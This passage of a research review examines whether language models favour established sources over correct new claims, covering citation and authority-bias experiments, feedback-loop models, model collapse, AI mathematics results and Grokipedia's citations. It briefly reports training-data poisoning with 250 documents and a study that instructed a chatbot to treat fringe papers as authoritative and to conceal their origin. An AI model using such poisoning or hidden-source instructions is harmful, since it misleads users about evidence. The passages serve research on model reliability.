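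Weaker competition explains part of the rise. Suppose a model chooses one of three papers and is three times as likely to pick a given real paper as a given AI-written one. If all three are real, each has a one-in-three chance. If only one is real, its chance rises to 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60%, even though the model's preference hasn't changed. The data fit this explanation. Within a single round, the same real paper was chosen less often when its panel happened to include more real papers. Its chance fell by 3.1 percentage points per additional real paper in the most affected model and by 0.3 in the least.

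The researchers attribute only part of the rise to competition, because later generations of AI-written papers also attracted fewer citations than the first. The experiment also provides little evidence about how models treat correct new ideas, because the new papers were AI-written and may have deserved less attention, and it included no new discoveries by human authors.

### Changing the status and keeping the content

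In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 250 questions about computer science. For each question, a model saw ten papers and recommended one. Every entry listed the venue (the journal or conference), the citation count, and the authors' institutions and h-indexes. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The researchers then swapped these details between high-status and low-status papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged.

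The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. This figure probably overstates the effect of status. The models ran at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so a model may give different answers to the same question. The distribution of the choices is more informative. The table groups papers by their real standing, regardless of the details the model was given.

| Real standing | Share of candidates | Chosen with true details | Chosen after the swap |
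|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent papers | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

Both content and status seem to have mattered, because the swap almost exactly cancelled the advantage of the high-status papers. The last two columns would be the same if the models had judged only the abstracts, and the low-status papers would have taken the lead after the swap if the models had judged only status. Consistent with this, only 40.9% of the changes after a swap went towards a paper with a higher authority score.

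Adding prestige to an ordinary paper had a much smaller effect. When the researchers gave middle-ranking papers elite venues, famous authors and inflated citation counts, 68.2% of the resulting changes in the models' choices were towards higher authority. But the models chose the promoted papers only 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

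In a pilot with three small models, citation count was a fairly weak cue, with a weight of 0.14. Venue had the most influence (0.35), followed by the authors' typical h-index (0.29) and the highest h-index among them (0.19). Institution had the least (0.03). Venue may matter more than citation count, which is just a number, because web text often mentions a venue's name alongside praise.

The researchers also tried to correct the bias with instructions. With a neutral prompt, the swap changed 44.2% of picks. A mild instruction to consider only technical contribution reduced this to 41.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The mild instruction's key sentence told the model to disregard author fame, institutional prestige, h-index and citation counts, but didn't mention venue, the strongest cue. For the three leading commercial models combined, the mild instruction increased the share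 of changed picks by 3.9 percentage points. A forceful instruction to ignore all prestige and judge only the abstract reduced the overall rate to 31.4%.

The models' explanations for their picks improved much more than the picks did. Under the forceful instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned signs of authority fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, a drop of about three-quarters, while changes in the picks fell by less than a third. Someone who checked only the explanations would think the instruction had nearly solved the problem.

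### Official sources against repetition

Scholarly status is one kind of authority. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested a broader kind with invented facts from invented sources, so that the models couldn't rely on anything they already knew. A model might see two tables that disagreed about a fictional person's nationality, one from a government registry and one from a social media user, and then have to choose an answer. The researchers measured the preference for a source as the change in probability when they added the source labels:

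$$\text{Preference} = P(A \mid \text{labels}) - P(A \mid \text{no labels})$$

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without labels and 60% when A is labelled as coming from the registry, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points.

Across 13 open models, the overall order of preference was government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Circulation and follower counts measure popularity, so this preference is closer to favouring highly cited work than to favouring correct work.

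Repetition reversed this order. When the prompt showed the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's table, with an average shift of 30 points. Two tables from two different users produced a similar shift, of 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, preferences moved by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. Repeating the text therefore had much more effect than adding a second source. This is almost the opposite of sound practice, since Danchev and colleagues found agreement most informative when it came from separate groups.

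Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. The method preserves whatever ranking of sources the model started with, so it protects against a rumour that someone posts many times but does not help a lone individual who is right.

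The setting was artificial because the models had to choose between equally plausible facts without reasoning, whereas most real disputes offer some evidence beyond the name of the source. Repeating a table in a prompt also differs from repeating a document in training, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a developer's weighting of training data.

### What comes from the training data?

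The evidence is strongest for a link between how often a corpus mentions a paper and how well a model recalls it. Papers with more citations tend to be mentioned more often in open corpora and recalled better by every model tested. Niimi notes that earlier work on memorisation also found that models reproduce a text more reliably when the corpus repeats it more often. But this link can favour cited work even without credibility weighting. If a developer trained on every scientific paper once, the title of a paper with a thousand citations would still appear in a thousand reference lists, while an uncited paper's title would appear only in the paper itself. Weighting papers by citations would widen that gap.

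The preference for official sources must also come from training, because the sources were fictional and the models could only have applied a general pattern. It's less clear which stage of training produced it. All 13 models had been tuned to follow instructions, which could have strengthened a preference learned from web text or created a new one. Running the same test on the versions from before that tuning would help to distinguish these possibilities. Jinadu and colleagues suspect that later tuning made the leading commercial models less sensitive to status, but those models are probably also much larger than the open ones in the study.

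The shared ranking of papers is the hardest result to trace to a cause. Models from three companies may agree because they learned from much of the same web text, because the companies tune them in similar ways, or because some papers are more central to the subject. Comparing matched models trained on differently weighted corpora could distinguish these explanations, but none of the studies had such models.

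Nor did any of them check whether the favoured papers were right.

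## Would the distortion grow or correct itself over time?

A model's preference for established work would do more damage if it shaped the text that trains the next model. This feedback can deepen the distortion, but is unlikely to make it permanent while enough people keep gathering evidence without relying on the model. Models have also begun to solve open problems in mathematics, where others can check the proofs. There is much less evidence on whether they can make similar progress in subjects where a claim takes years to test.

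### How the loop works

A model trained on credibility-weighted text favours established claims and well-known papers. People who write with its help repeat some of those claims and cite some of those papers. Their articles enter the next model's training data, and their citations and links raise the credibility scores of the work the first model already favoured.

A simple equation shows how far this could go. Let $x_t$ be the share of text on some question that supports a correct new claim when a developer trains model number $t$. Then

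$$x_{t+1} = (1-a)\,e + a\,d\,x_t$$

A fraction $a$ of the next batch of text repeats the model's view. The rest comes from people who judge the evidence for themselves, and a share $e$ of their text supports the claim. Credibility weighting multiplies the claim's share by $d$, so the model's own support for it is $d\,x_t$. After several generations the share settles at

$$x^* = \frac{(1-a)\,e}{1-a\,d}$$

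Suppose 80% of the independent text supports the claim and weighting cuts its share by 30%, so $e$ is 0.8 and $d$ is 0.7.

| New text that repeats the model | Long-run share of text supporting the claim | Long-run support in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 56% |
| 10% | 77% | 54% |
| 50% | 62% | 43% |
| 90% | 22% | 15% |

The inputs are invented, but the general pattern doesn't depend on them. Feedback increases the loss for a few generations, then the loss levels off. The claim would vanish only if nearly everyone repeated the model's output, or if $e$ fell because people had stopped looking at the evidence.

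Nobody knows the real value of $a$, and it is hard to measure. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. A detector of AI-written text would not flag the article, even though its content came from the model. Writers who all relied on Google's top results could have the same effect, but AI makes such articles much easier to write.

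*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that as chatbots become easier to use than alternatives such as libraries, people will meet fewer views beyond those the chatbots repeat. That is plausible, but a person who hears a familiar view from a chatbot might have heard it from a search engine or a textbook instead. The loop adds to the distortion only if the chatbot favors conventional views more than the source it replaced.

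### Do scientists who use AI cover less ground?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a classifier to read titles and abstracts and identify papers that used AI. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect). It identified 310,957 papers, 0.75% of the total.

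Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared scientists whose careers had started similarly.

As a group, the AI papers covered less ground. Hao and colleagues converted each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant paper:

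$$\mathrm{KE} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $c$ is the average position of the $n$ papers in the batch. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others, and it was shorter in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine this measure, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers are spread over topics.

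Papers that built on the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as researchers crowding around one popular result without engaging with each other. Citations were also distributed more unequally among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for non-AI papers. However, an AI paper and the papers that cited it covered 3.46% more ground, on average, than a non-AI paper and its citers.

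The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. If the AI papers added to other research without replacing it, science as a whole need not have narrowed. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Most of the AI in the study was also very different from a chatbot. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which grew out of Pearson's 1901 paper. These tools analyse measurements and don't recommend references. The researchers found similar patterns in papers from the large language model era, but they call that analysis preliminary.

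Hao and colleagues found that scientists adopted AI most where data were plentiful, and that a topic's earlier impact and funding priority were barely related to adoption. The concentration therefore reflects a bias towards questions with large datasets. A correct new idea could be neglected for lack of data, but this bias wouldn't favour an established answer over its rival.

Citation weighting would amplify this bias a little. AI papers received about twice as many citations a year as other papers, so weighting by citations would raise their share of a corpus of all these papers from 0.75% to about 1.5%.

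### Settling too early on the worse theory

The equation above treats independent evidence as fixed. In practice, researchers who think a theory is wrong stop testing it, so no evidence arrives that could change their minds. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem in papers from 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model using the example of doctors who must choose between two drugs.

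Every doctor knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one works with probability $0.5+\varphi$, but the doctors know only that it is either that or $0.5-\varphi$. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better and treats a batch of patients with whichever drug currently looks better. The doctors then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. A doctor who goes back to the old drug learns nothing more about the new one from their own patients. If all the doctors go back, no more results on the new drug come in and the group is stuck with the worse treatment.

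Zollman compared groups in which all the doctors shared results with each other and groups in which each doctor shared results with only two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were wrong more often, because one run of unlucky results could lead everyone to abandon the new drug at once. In the less connected groups, a few doctors usually kept using it long enough for better results to appear.

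If every researcher in a field consulted the same chatbot, it would connect them in roughly this way. Ulcer treatment fits the model well, because a doctor who prescribes acid-reducing drugs learns nothing about whether antibiotics would work.

But the harm from being well connected appears mostly when the two drugs are hard to tell apart. Zollman set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%, so close to the old drug's that a batch of 1,000 patients has about a 46% chance of making it look worse. With a success rate of 53%, that chance is about 3%. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with six doctors and found that the sparse network's advantage was about 2 percentage points at a success rate of 51% and effectively zero from 53% upwards. The advantage was larger when each batch was small. They conclude that telling researchers to communicate less is bad advice, because it slows learning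 and seldom prevents mistakes.

Zollman's broader point, that a community does better if different opinions survive for a while, held up across the models. Sparse communication and stubbornness are two ways to achieve this. An AI that made everyone give up on a minority theory sooner would do the most harm where the theories differ only slightly in their predictions or each study is small, as with claims about diet and many claims in psychology. A treatment that stops most ulcers from coming back is a much easier case, because a few stubborn researchers can produce convincing results.

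### How much trust produces lock-in?

Qiu and colleagues put a number on the mutual trust that their version of lock-in requires. In their model, one AI and $N-1$ users estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements and from each other. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. Confidence that travels from the users to the AI and back is multiplied by

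$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

The group locks into a belief if the number of users multiplied by both weights is above 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, so old confidence grows by 44% on every round trip. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence. With both weights at 0.08, the product is 0.64, so recycled confidence shrinks toward zero and the group converges on the truth.

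Qiu and colleagues point out that trust usually shrinks as a group grows. Five friends, for example, may sway someone more than a poll of five million people. Even millions of users may therefore not be enough to bring the product above 1.

Their theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it proves only that a locked-in group never reaches exactly the right value. The group could still stop within a tenth of a percent of it. In the model, users' early errors are random and independent, so with many users they should largely cancel. A group whose members all started with the same mistake would end up much further off, and a field with a wrong established view is closer to that case.

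The researchers also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred agents, each played by GPT-4.1 Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority" whose only source was the agents' own opinions. Over 200 rounds the opinions converged, and on all four subjects they ended near one extreme. The researchers instructed the agents how far to trust the authority, and no new evidence entered the simulation. Qiu and colleagues list adding evidence as a next step.

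The researchers took their real-world data from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They arranged 5.4 million concepts from the conversations in a tree and scored the diversity of a set of concepts from 0, when all are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated. The main analysis used concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' own messages.

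If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human text, replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacement dates with usable data. Over the long run, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance.

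The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data also consist of what people typed into a chatbot, and that may change because people bring it different tasks. A narrower range of topics doesn't mean users came to share a belief, let alone a false one.

### Will people keep producing new evidence?

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models people who can either pay full price to sample from everything known about a subject or pay less for an AI that returns mostly typical views. Under the simulation's default settings, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth when the AI is 20% cheaper than when there is no discount. This figure is not a prediction about any real society.

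The outcome depends on whether people recognize the value of the knowledge they lack. In Peterson's model, some learners will make the effort to find rare knowledge if they expect it to be valuable, and this can prevent the collapse. A correct new idea starts out as rare knowledge, but few people can tell in advance that it is worth the effort.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the effort people put into their own problems, which also adds a little to what everyone knows. For example, a doctor who investigates why one patient isn't getting better may notice something that helps others. If an AI gives good advice for each case, people investigate less and shared knowledge grows more slowly. At worst, according to the summary in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), society's useful general knowledge gradually disappears.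 These models describe how $a$ in the loop equation could rise and how independent text could become too scarce to correct the AI model.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but argues that the collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. It also disputes their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Recent results in mathematics make that assumption hard to defend.

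A similar problem arises without AI, and *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) relates it to Rogers' paradox, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but copiers do well only while somebody else keeps track of a changing world. As copiers become more common, their information goes out of date. In Rogers' model, copying spreads until copiers do no better than independent learners, so the population gains nothing on average. The problem partly corrects itself, because independent learning becomes more rewarding when few people do it. A researcher who tests a neglected theory has more to gain if everyone else is repeating a chatbot, provided somebody will fund and publish the work.

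### Model collapse

Model collapse is the deterioration of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues, who brought the idea to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024, trained a small language model on text from its predecessor and repeated this for several generations. In one example that Peterson reproduces, the prompt was about medieval church architecture, and by the ninth generation the model was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

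Rare material disappears first, and that would include new claims, which are rare by definition. If one document in 1,000 supports an idea and a developer draws 1,000 documents at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them supports it. A model trained on a sample without the idea can't pass it on.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this happens because each generation's text replaces the previous one's. Real developers mostly add new text to old. In a simple regression model, replacing the data increases the error in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the original error. If the data accumulate, the newest output is an ever smaller part of the total, and the error is at most

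$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the original, however many generations follow.

Later work has mostly made total collapse look less likely. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse and argued that several of the best-known disaster scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions and are easy to avoid.

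Keeping the old human text in the training data helps less with new claims that are correct. That text preserves what people knew before language models existed, so it doesn't contain a claim first made last year. It also preserves the established errors.

Filtering the models' output brings back a version of the original problem. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses what happens when a developer keeps only the AI-written examples that a verifier approves. Quality improves at first, but in the long run the model converges on whatever the verifier treats as true. A verifier that scored text by agreement with established sources would therefore pull each generation of models towards those sources, and the models might meanwhile become more fluent and accurate on most subjects.

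### Retraining and search

Frequent retraining limits how long a model keeps an error after specialists have dropped it, but it can't make specialists change their minds faster. If a correct claim needs eight years to win citations and a developer trains a new model every year, the claim will take between eight and nine years to reach a model. Training every month would shorten that by less than a year. The old documents also remain in the corpus, so they may outnumber documents supporting the new view for years after most specialists have abandoned the established one.

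Search can shorten the delay, because a model can use a new paper it finds while answering even if the paper wasn't in its training data. This should help most with obscure findings, which models seldom recall unprompted. But the simulations in *RAG Collapse* show that search can also return pages the model itself wrote, and that its answers narrow as it draws on them.

Finding the evidence is also no use if the model gives it little weight. A researcher could test for this with models trained only on old text, such as talkie, whose corpus ends in 1930. The test would show the model evidence for an idea that was heterodox at the cutoff but is now accepted, and measure how far its answer moved. Evidence for an idea that later failed would be the control, because a model whose answer moves toward any evidence it is shown would pass the first half of the test.

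### What AI has done in mathematics

The strongest evidence that models can get past established ideas comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November 2026 while working with internal Claude models.

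In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems its model attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

Models can apparently use work that isn't famous. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics, is one he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. The model applied it to two problems that Sauer calls as far apart as possible. This is one anecdote, but it shows a model finding a new use for a specialist technique, which is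 how many of the papers known as sleeping beauties eventually became famous.

Most of the results still didn't contradict anything mathematicians believed. Many specialists already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. The results closest to heterodox claims were the 78 counterexamples, out of 372 results, which refuted general statements that somebody had proposed. djbinder also ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so the count of 32 covers questions that already had plenty of attention.

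Mathematics is unusually well protected against lock-in because a proof is valid if every step follows, whoever wrote it and however few people have cited it. The program Lean has checked every step of 42% of OpenAI's results. Mistakes also came to light quickly, and within days of the release OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Developers can also reward a model during training for answers that pass checks like Lean's, so that it learns from correct answers regardless of how often the corpus repeats the wrong one.

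### Claims without a quick check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so this gap may not last.

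Better reasoning wouldn't remove the wait for evidence. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. In 1984, a model that weighed Marshall and Warren's biopsies perfectly could have rated the bacterium a likely cause of ulcers, but somebody would still have had to give patients antibiotics and see whether their ulcers came back. During such a wait, people keep writing and citing based on the established view, so the loop has time to take effect.

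AI could also affect which claims get tested and published. Qiu and colleagues suggest that authors and reviewers may both rely on language models, so that the models' biases shape a paper and then influence whether it is published. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), which reports a large randomised experiment, raises the related concern that AI feedback may standardise research, citing emerging evidence that AI can improve individual work while reducing variety across a group.

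AI reviewers may give little weight to novelty. In a study first released in 2023, Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 commented on the novelty of research papers about a tenth as often as human reviewers did. This could help an unorthodox paper if the model judged its methods without penalizing its conclusion. It could also hurt a paper whose main merit is a new idea that isn't yet fully supported. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may review differently.

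## How large is the distortion, set against the errors that filtering removes?

A filter that favours accepted claims can remove half the errors in a corpus along with most of its correct new ideas. In a worked example with guessed inputs, it removes about 55 false heterodox claims for every true one. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how many heterodox claims are true, and nobody has measured either. There is more evidence on what happens when a model relies on sources that specialists reject.

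### Ten fringe papers as the only authority

The fine-structure constant sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure it very precisely, but no accepted theory predicts its value. Many authors on viXra, a website for papers outside the scientific mainstream, claim to have derived that value.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) uploaded ten of these papers to a custom version of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1. They built a second chatbot with ten viXra papers on gravitational waves. They instructed each chatbot to treat its papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject.

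Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, standard ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe chatbot 1.4. On the fine-structure constant, the fringe chatbot got mostly zeros. The non-physicists on the team couldn't tell the good answers from the bad ones without help, because both were fluent and detailed.

When the researchers asked whether a deeper law explains the constant, the fringe chatbot gave ten explanations, including the packing of spheres inside particles, knots in spacetime and the mathematics of chaos. It presented them as a literature in broad agreement, but they are rivals, so few of them can be right. The knot model, for example, puts the inverse of the constant at about 136.85, while the measured value is 137.036. A question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, which is a good reason to expect most heterodox claims to be false.

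The marks probably exaggerate the gap somewhat. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and set the questions, and three of the five questions on the constant were about connections that fringe authors propose.

A bigger limitation is that nobody changed the training data. The instructions gave ten papers authority over everything else the model had learned, which is far more extreme than loosening a filter. Standard ChatGPT gave mainstream answers, and Collins and colleagues say this is because most online text about technical subjects is mainstream. So a corpus without credibility weighting would probably still favour established physics.

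Outnumbering bad documents with good ones doesn't always protect a model. Collins and colleagues cite work in which as few as 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of several sizes. But unlike people who write ordinary fringe papers, attackers write these documents to plant a specific behaviour.

### One pseudo-scientific statement and many models

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested a claim that mixes accepted science with an unsupported conclusion. They based it on the writings of Frank Salter, who argues that ethnic groups have genetic interests which migration threatens. The claim extends kin selection, the idea that evolution can favour helping one's relatives, to whole populations. The researchers reject this extension because genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to variation between them.

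Scarso and colleagues asked each model to rate the statement's reliability from 0 to 100, usually 20 times. In November 2025, two fast versions of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged 75 and 70. The paper describes this as two to five times the score of all other models, which slightly overstates the gap. Versions of the same two models that reason before answering scored 50 to 54, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 45. The other fourteen scored between 15 and 40. All the models handled two control statements well, giving 95 to 100 to a summary of natural selection and 0 to 5 to the claim that children inherit muscles their parents built by exercise.

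The audit doesn't show that training data caused the high scores, though they look like a result of trusting sources that specialists reject. Grok 3 and the standard Grok 4 scored only 30 and 24. On Grok's website, Grok 4's scores ranged from 10 to 92 in late October 2025, then settled at 70 to 75 about two weeks later. The same model scored about 25 both times through xAI's developer interface. New instructions on the website could explain that pattern, whereas new training data would probably have changed both sets of scores. The audit also covers only one unsupported statement, so it can't show how Grok treats heterodox claims in general.

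### Why xAI distrusts accepted sources

xAI has given reasons for relying less on established sources. Musk said that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" and complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. He proposed that Grok should rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI should then retrain it on the result.

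xAI also put this distrust into Grok's instructions. In July 2025 it told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are substantiated, as Fortune (2025) reported. Grok 4's instructions ask it to look for sources representing all parties when a topic is contentious, according to The Decoder.

Part of this reasoning is sound, because asking for evidence is fairer to an unpopular claim than excluding it. But Grok's rewriting would also be a filter, because it would replace the judgement of editors and specialists with the output of a model trained on the corpus it was correcting.

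### What Grokipedia cites

Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia generated by Grok, puts some of these ideas into practice. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reports that its stated aim is to research the rest of the internet, correct Wikipedia's articles and add context. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, asked Grok how Grokipedia ranks its sources. For science, Grok's answer put peer-reviewed journals and experimental data at the top and marked down sources that dismiss a topic as "pseudoscience" without evidence. That answer may not describe how the system works.

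Triedman and Mantzarlis (*What did Elon change?*, 2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within days of its October 2025 launch and compared their citations with Wikipedia's.

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's editors rate the source generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| They rate it generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| They have blacklisted it | 0.04% | 0.1% |
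| It scores at least 0.6 out of 1 in a separate set of reliability ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows are biased towards Wikipedia, because its own editors wrote the ratings. The last row avoids that bias and shows a difference in the same direction. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles cited neither.

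*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compared 1,000 heavily edited articles. A version updated with data from September 2026 found that academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times higher on Grokipedia. This seems to conflict with the launch data, in which 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. However, Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work rather than each website, so they counted a scholarly book as academic even if the link went to Google Books. They also used a different set of articles and a later version of Grokipedia.

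Grokipedia may also cite Grok, the model that writes it. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations of conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. In one of them, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from the reply ended up in his Grokipedia article. Grok's claims can also reach other AI models through Grokipedia, which AI systems had cited about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026).

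Other comparisons concern style and political slant. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, studied 17,790 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's were longer and had fewer references per word. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four AI models judge articles about 1,394 politicians. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues also note that the average length of these Grokipedia articles fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500 between versions 0.1 and 0.2, so findings about the launch version may be out of date.

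By all these measures, Grokipedia relies more on sources that others distrust, but a distrusted source can be right. PolitiFact checked a sample of passages that differed from Wikipedia and found that the new material lacked supporting citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. Nobody has counted the correct claims that Grokipedia includes and Wikipedia leaves out, so the benefit of weaker filtering is unmeasured even in the best-studied example.

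### A worked estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains 10,000 claims, each appearing in only one document. Of these, 9,000 are established, and 90% of those are true. The other 1,000 are heterodox, and 2% of those are true, which makes 20 correct new claims.

A credibility filter keeps 95% of established claims, whether or not they are true. It keeps 20% of true heterodox claims and 10% of false ones.

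| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Established and true | 8,100 | 7,695 |
| Established and false | 900 | 855 |
| Heterodox and true | 20 | 4 |
| Heterodox and false | 980 | 98 |
| Share of all claims that are true | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The filter removes 927 of the 1,880 false claims, or about half. It also removes 421 true claims, but 405 of these are established, and in a real corpus other documents would repeat most of them. The serious loss is the other 16, out of 20 claims that were both new and correct.

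Filtering raises the share of false claims that are established from about half to 90%, because it removes very few established errors. Some of the 16 new claims it removed would have corrected those errors.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for detecting this loss. If the filter kept only 10% of the true heterodox claims, the same share as of the false ones, accuracy would still be 89.0%. If it removed every heterodox claim, accuracy would rise to 90.0%, so a developer who chose a filter by overall accuracy would remove all the true ones.

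Assuming one document per claim often overstates the loss. If ten documents support a true heterodox claim and the filter assesses each independently, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Ten documents would also give a false heterodox claim a 65% chance, so repetition helps rumours survive too. The documents may also share a website or a writing style, and the filter could then remove them all together.

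### Likelihood ratios and base rates

How well a filter separates true claims from false ones depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that it keeps a true claim divided by the chance that it keeps a false one. For the heterodox claims in the example, this is 20% divided by 10%, or 2. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a claim which survives the filter is true:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{kept})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{false})}$$

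Filtering doubles the odds that a heterodox claim is true, from 20 to 980 to 4 to 98, so the share of heterodox claims that are true rises from 2% to 3.9%. If the filter kept true and false heterodox claims at the same rate, a ratio of 1, that share would not change and filtering would only make the corpus more conventional. At a ratio below 1, the filter would remove true heterodox claims more readily than false ones.

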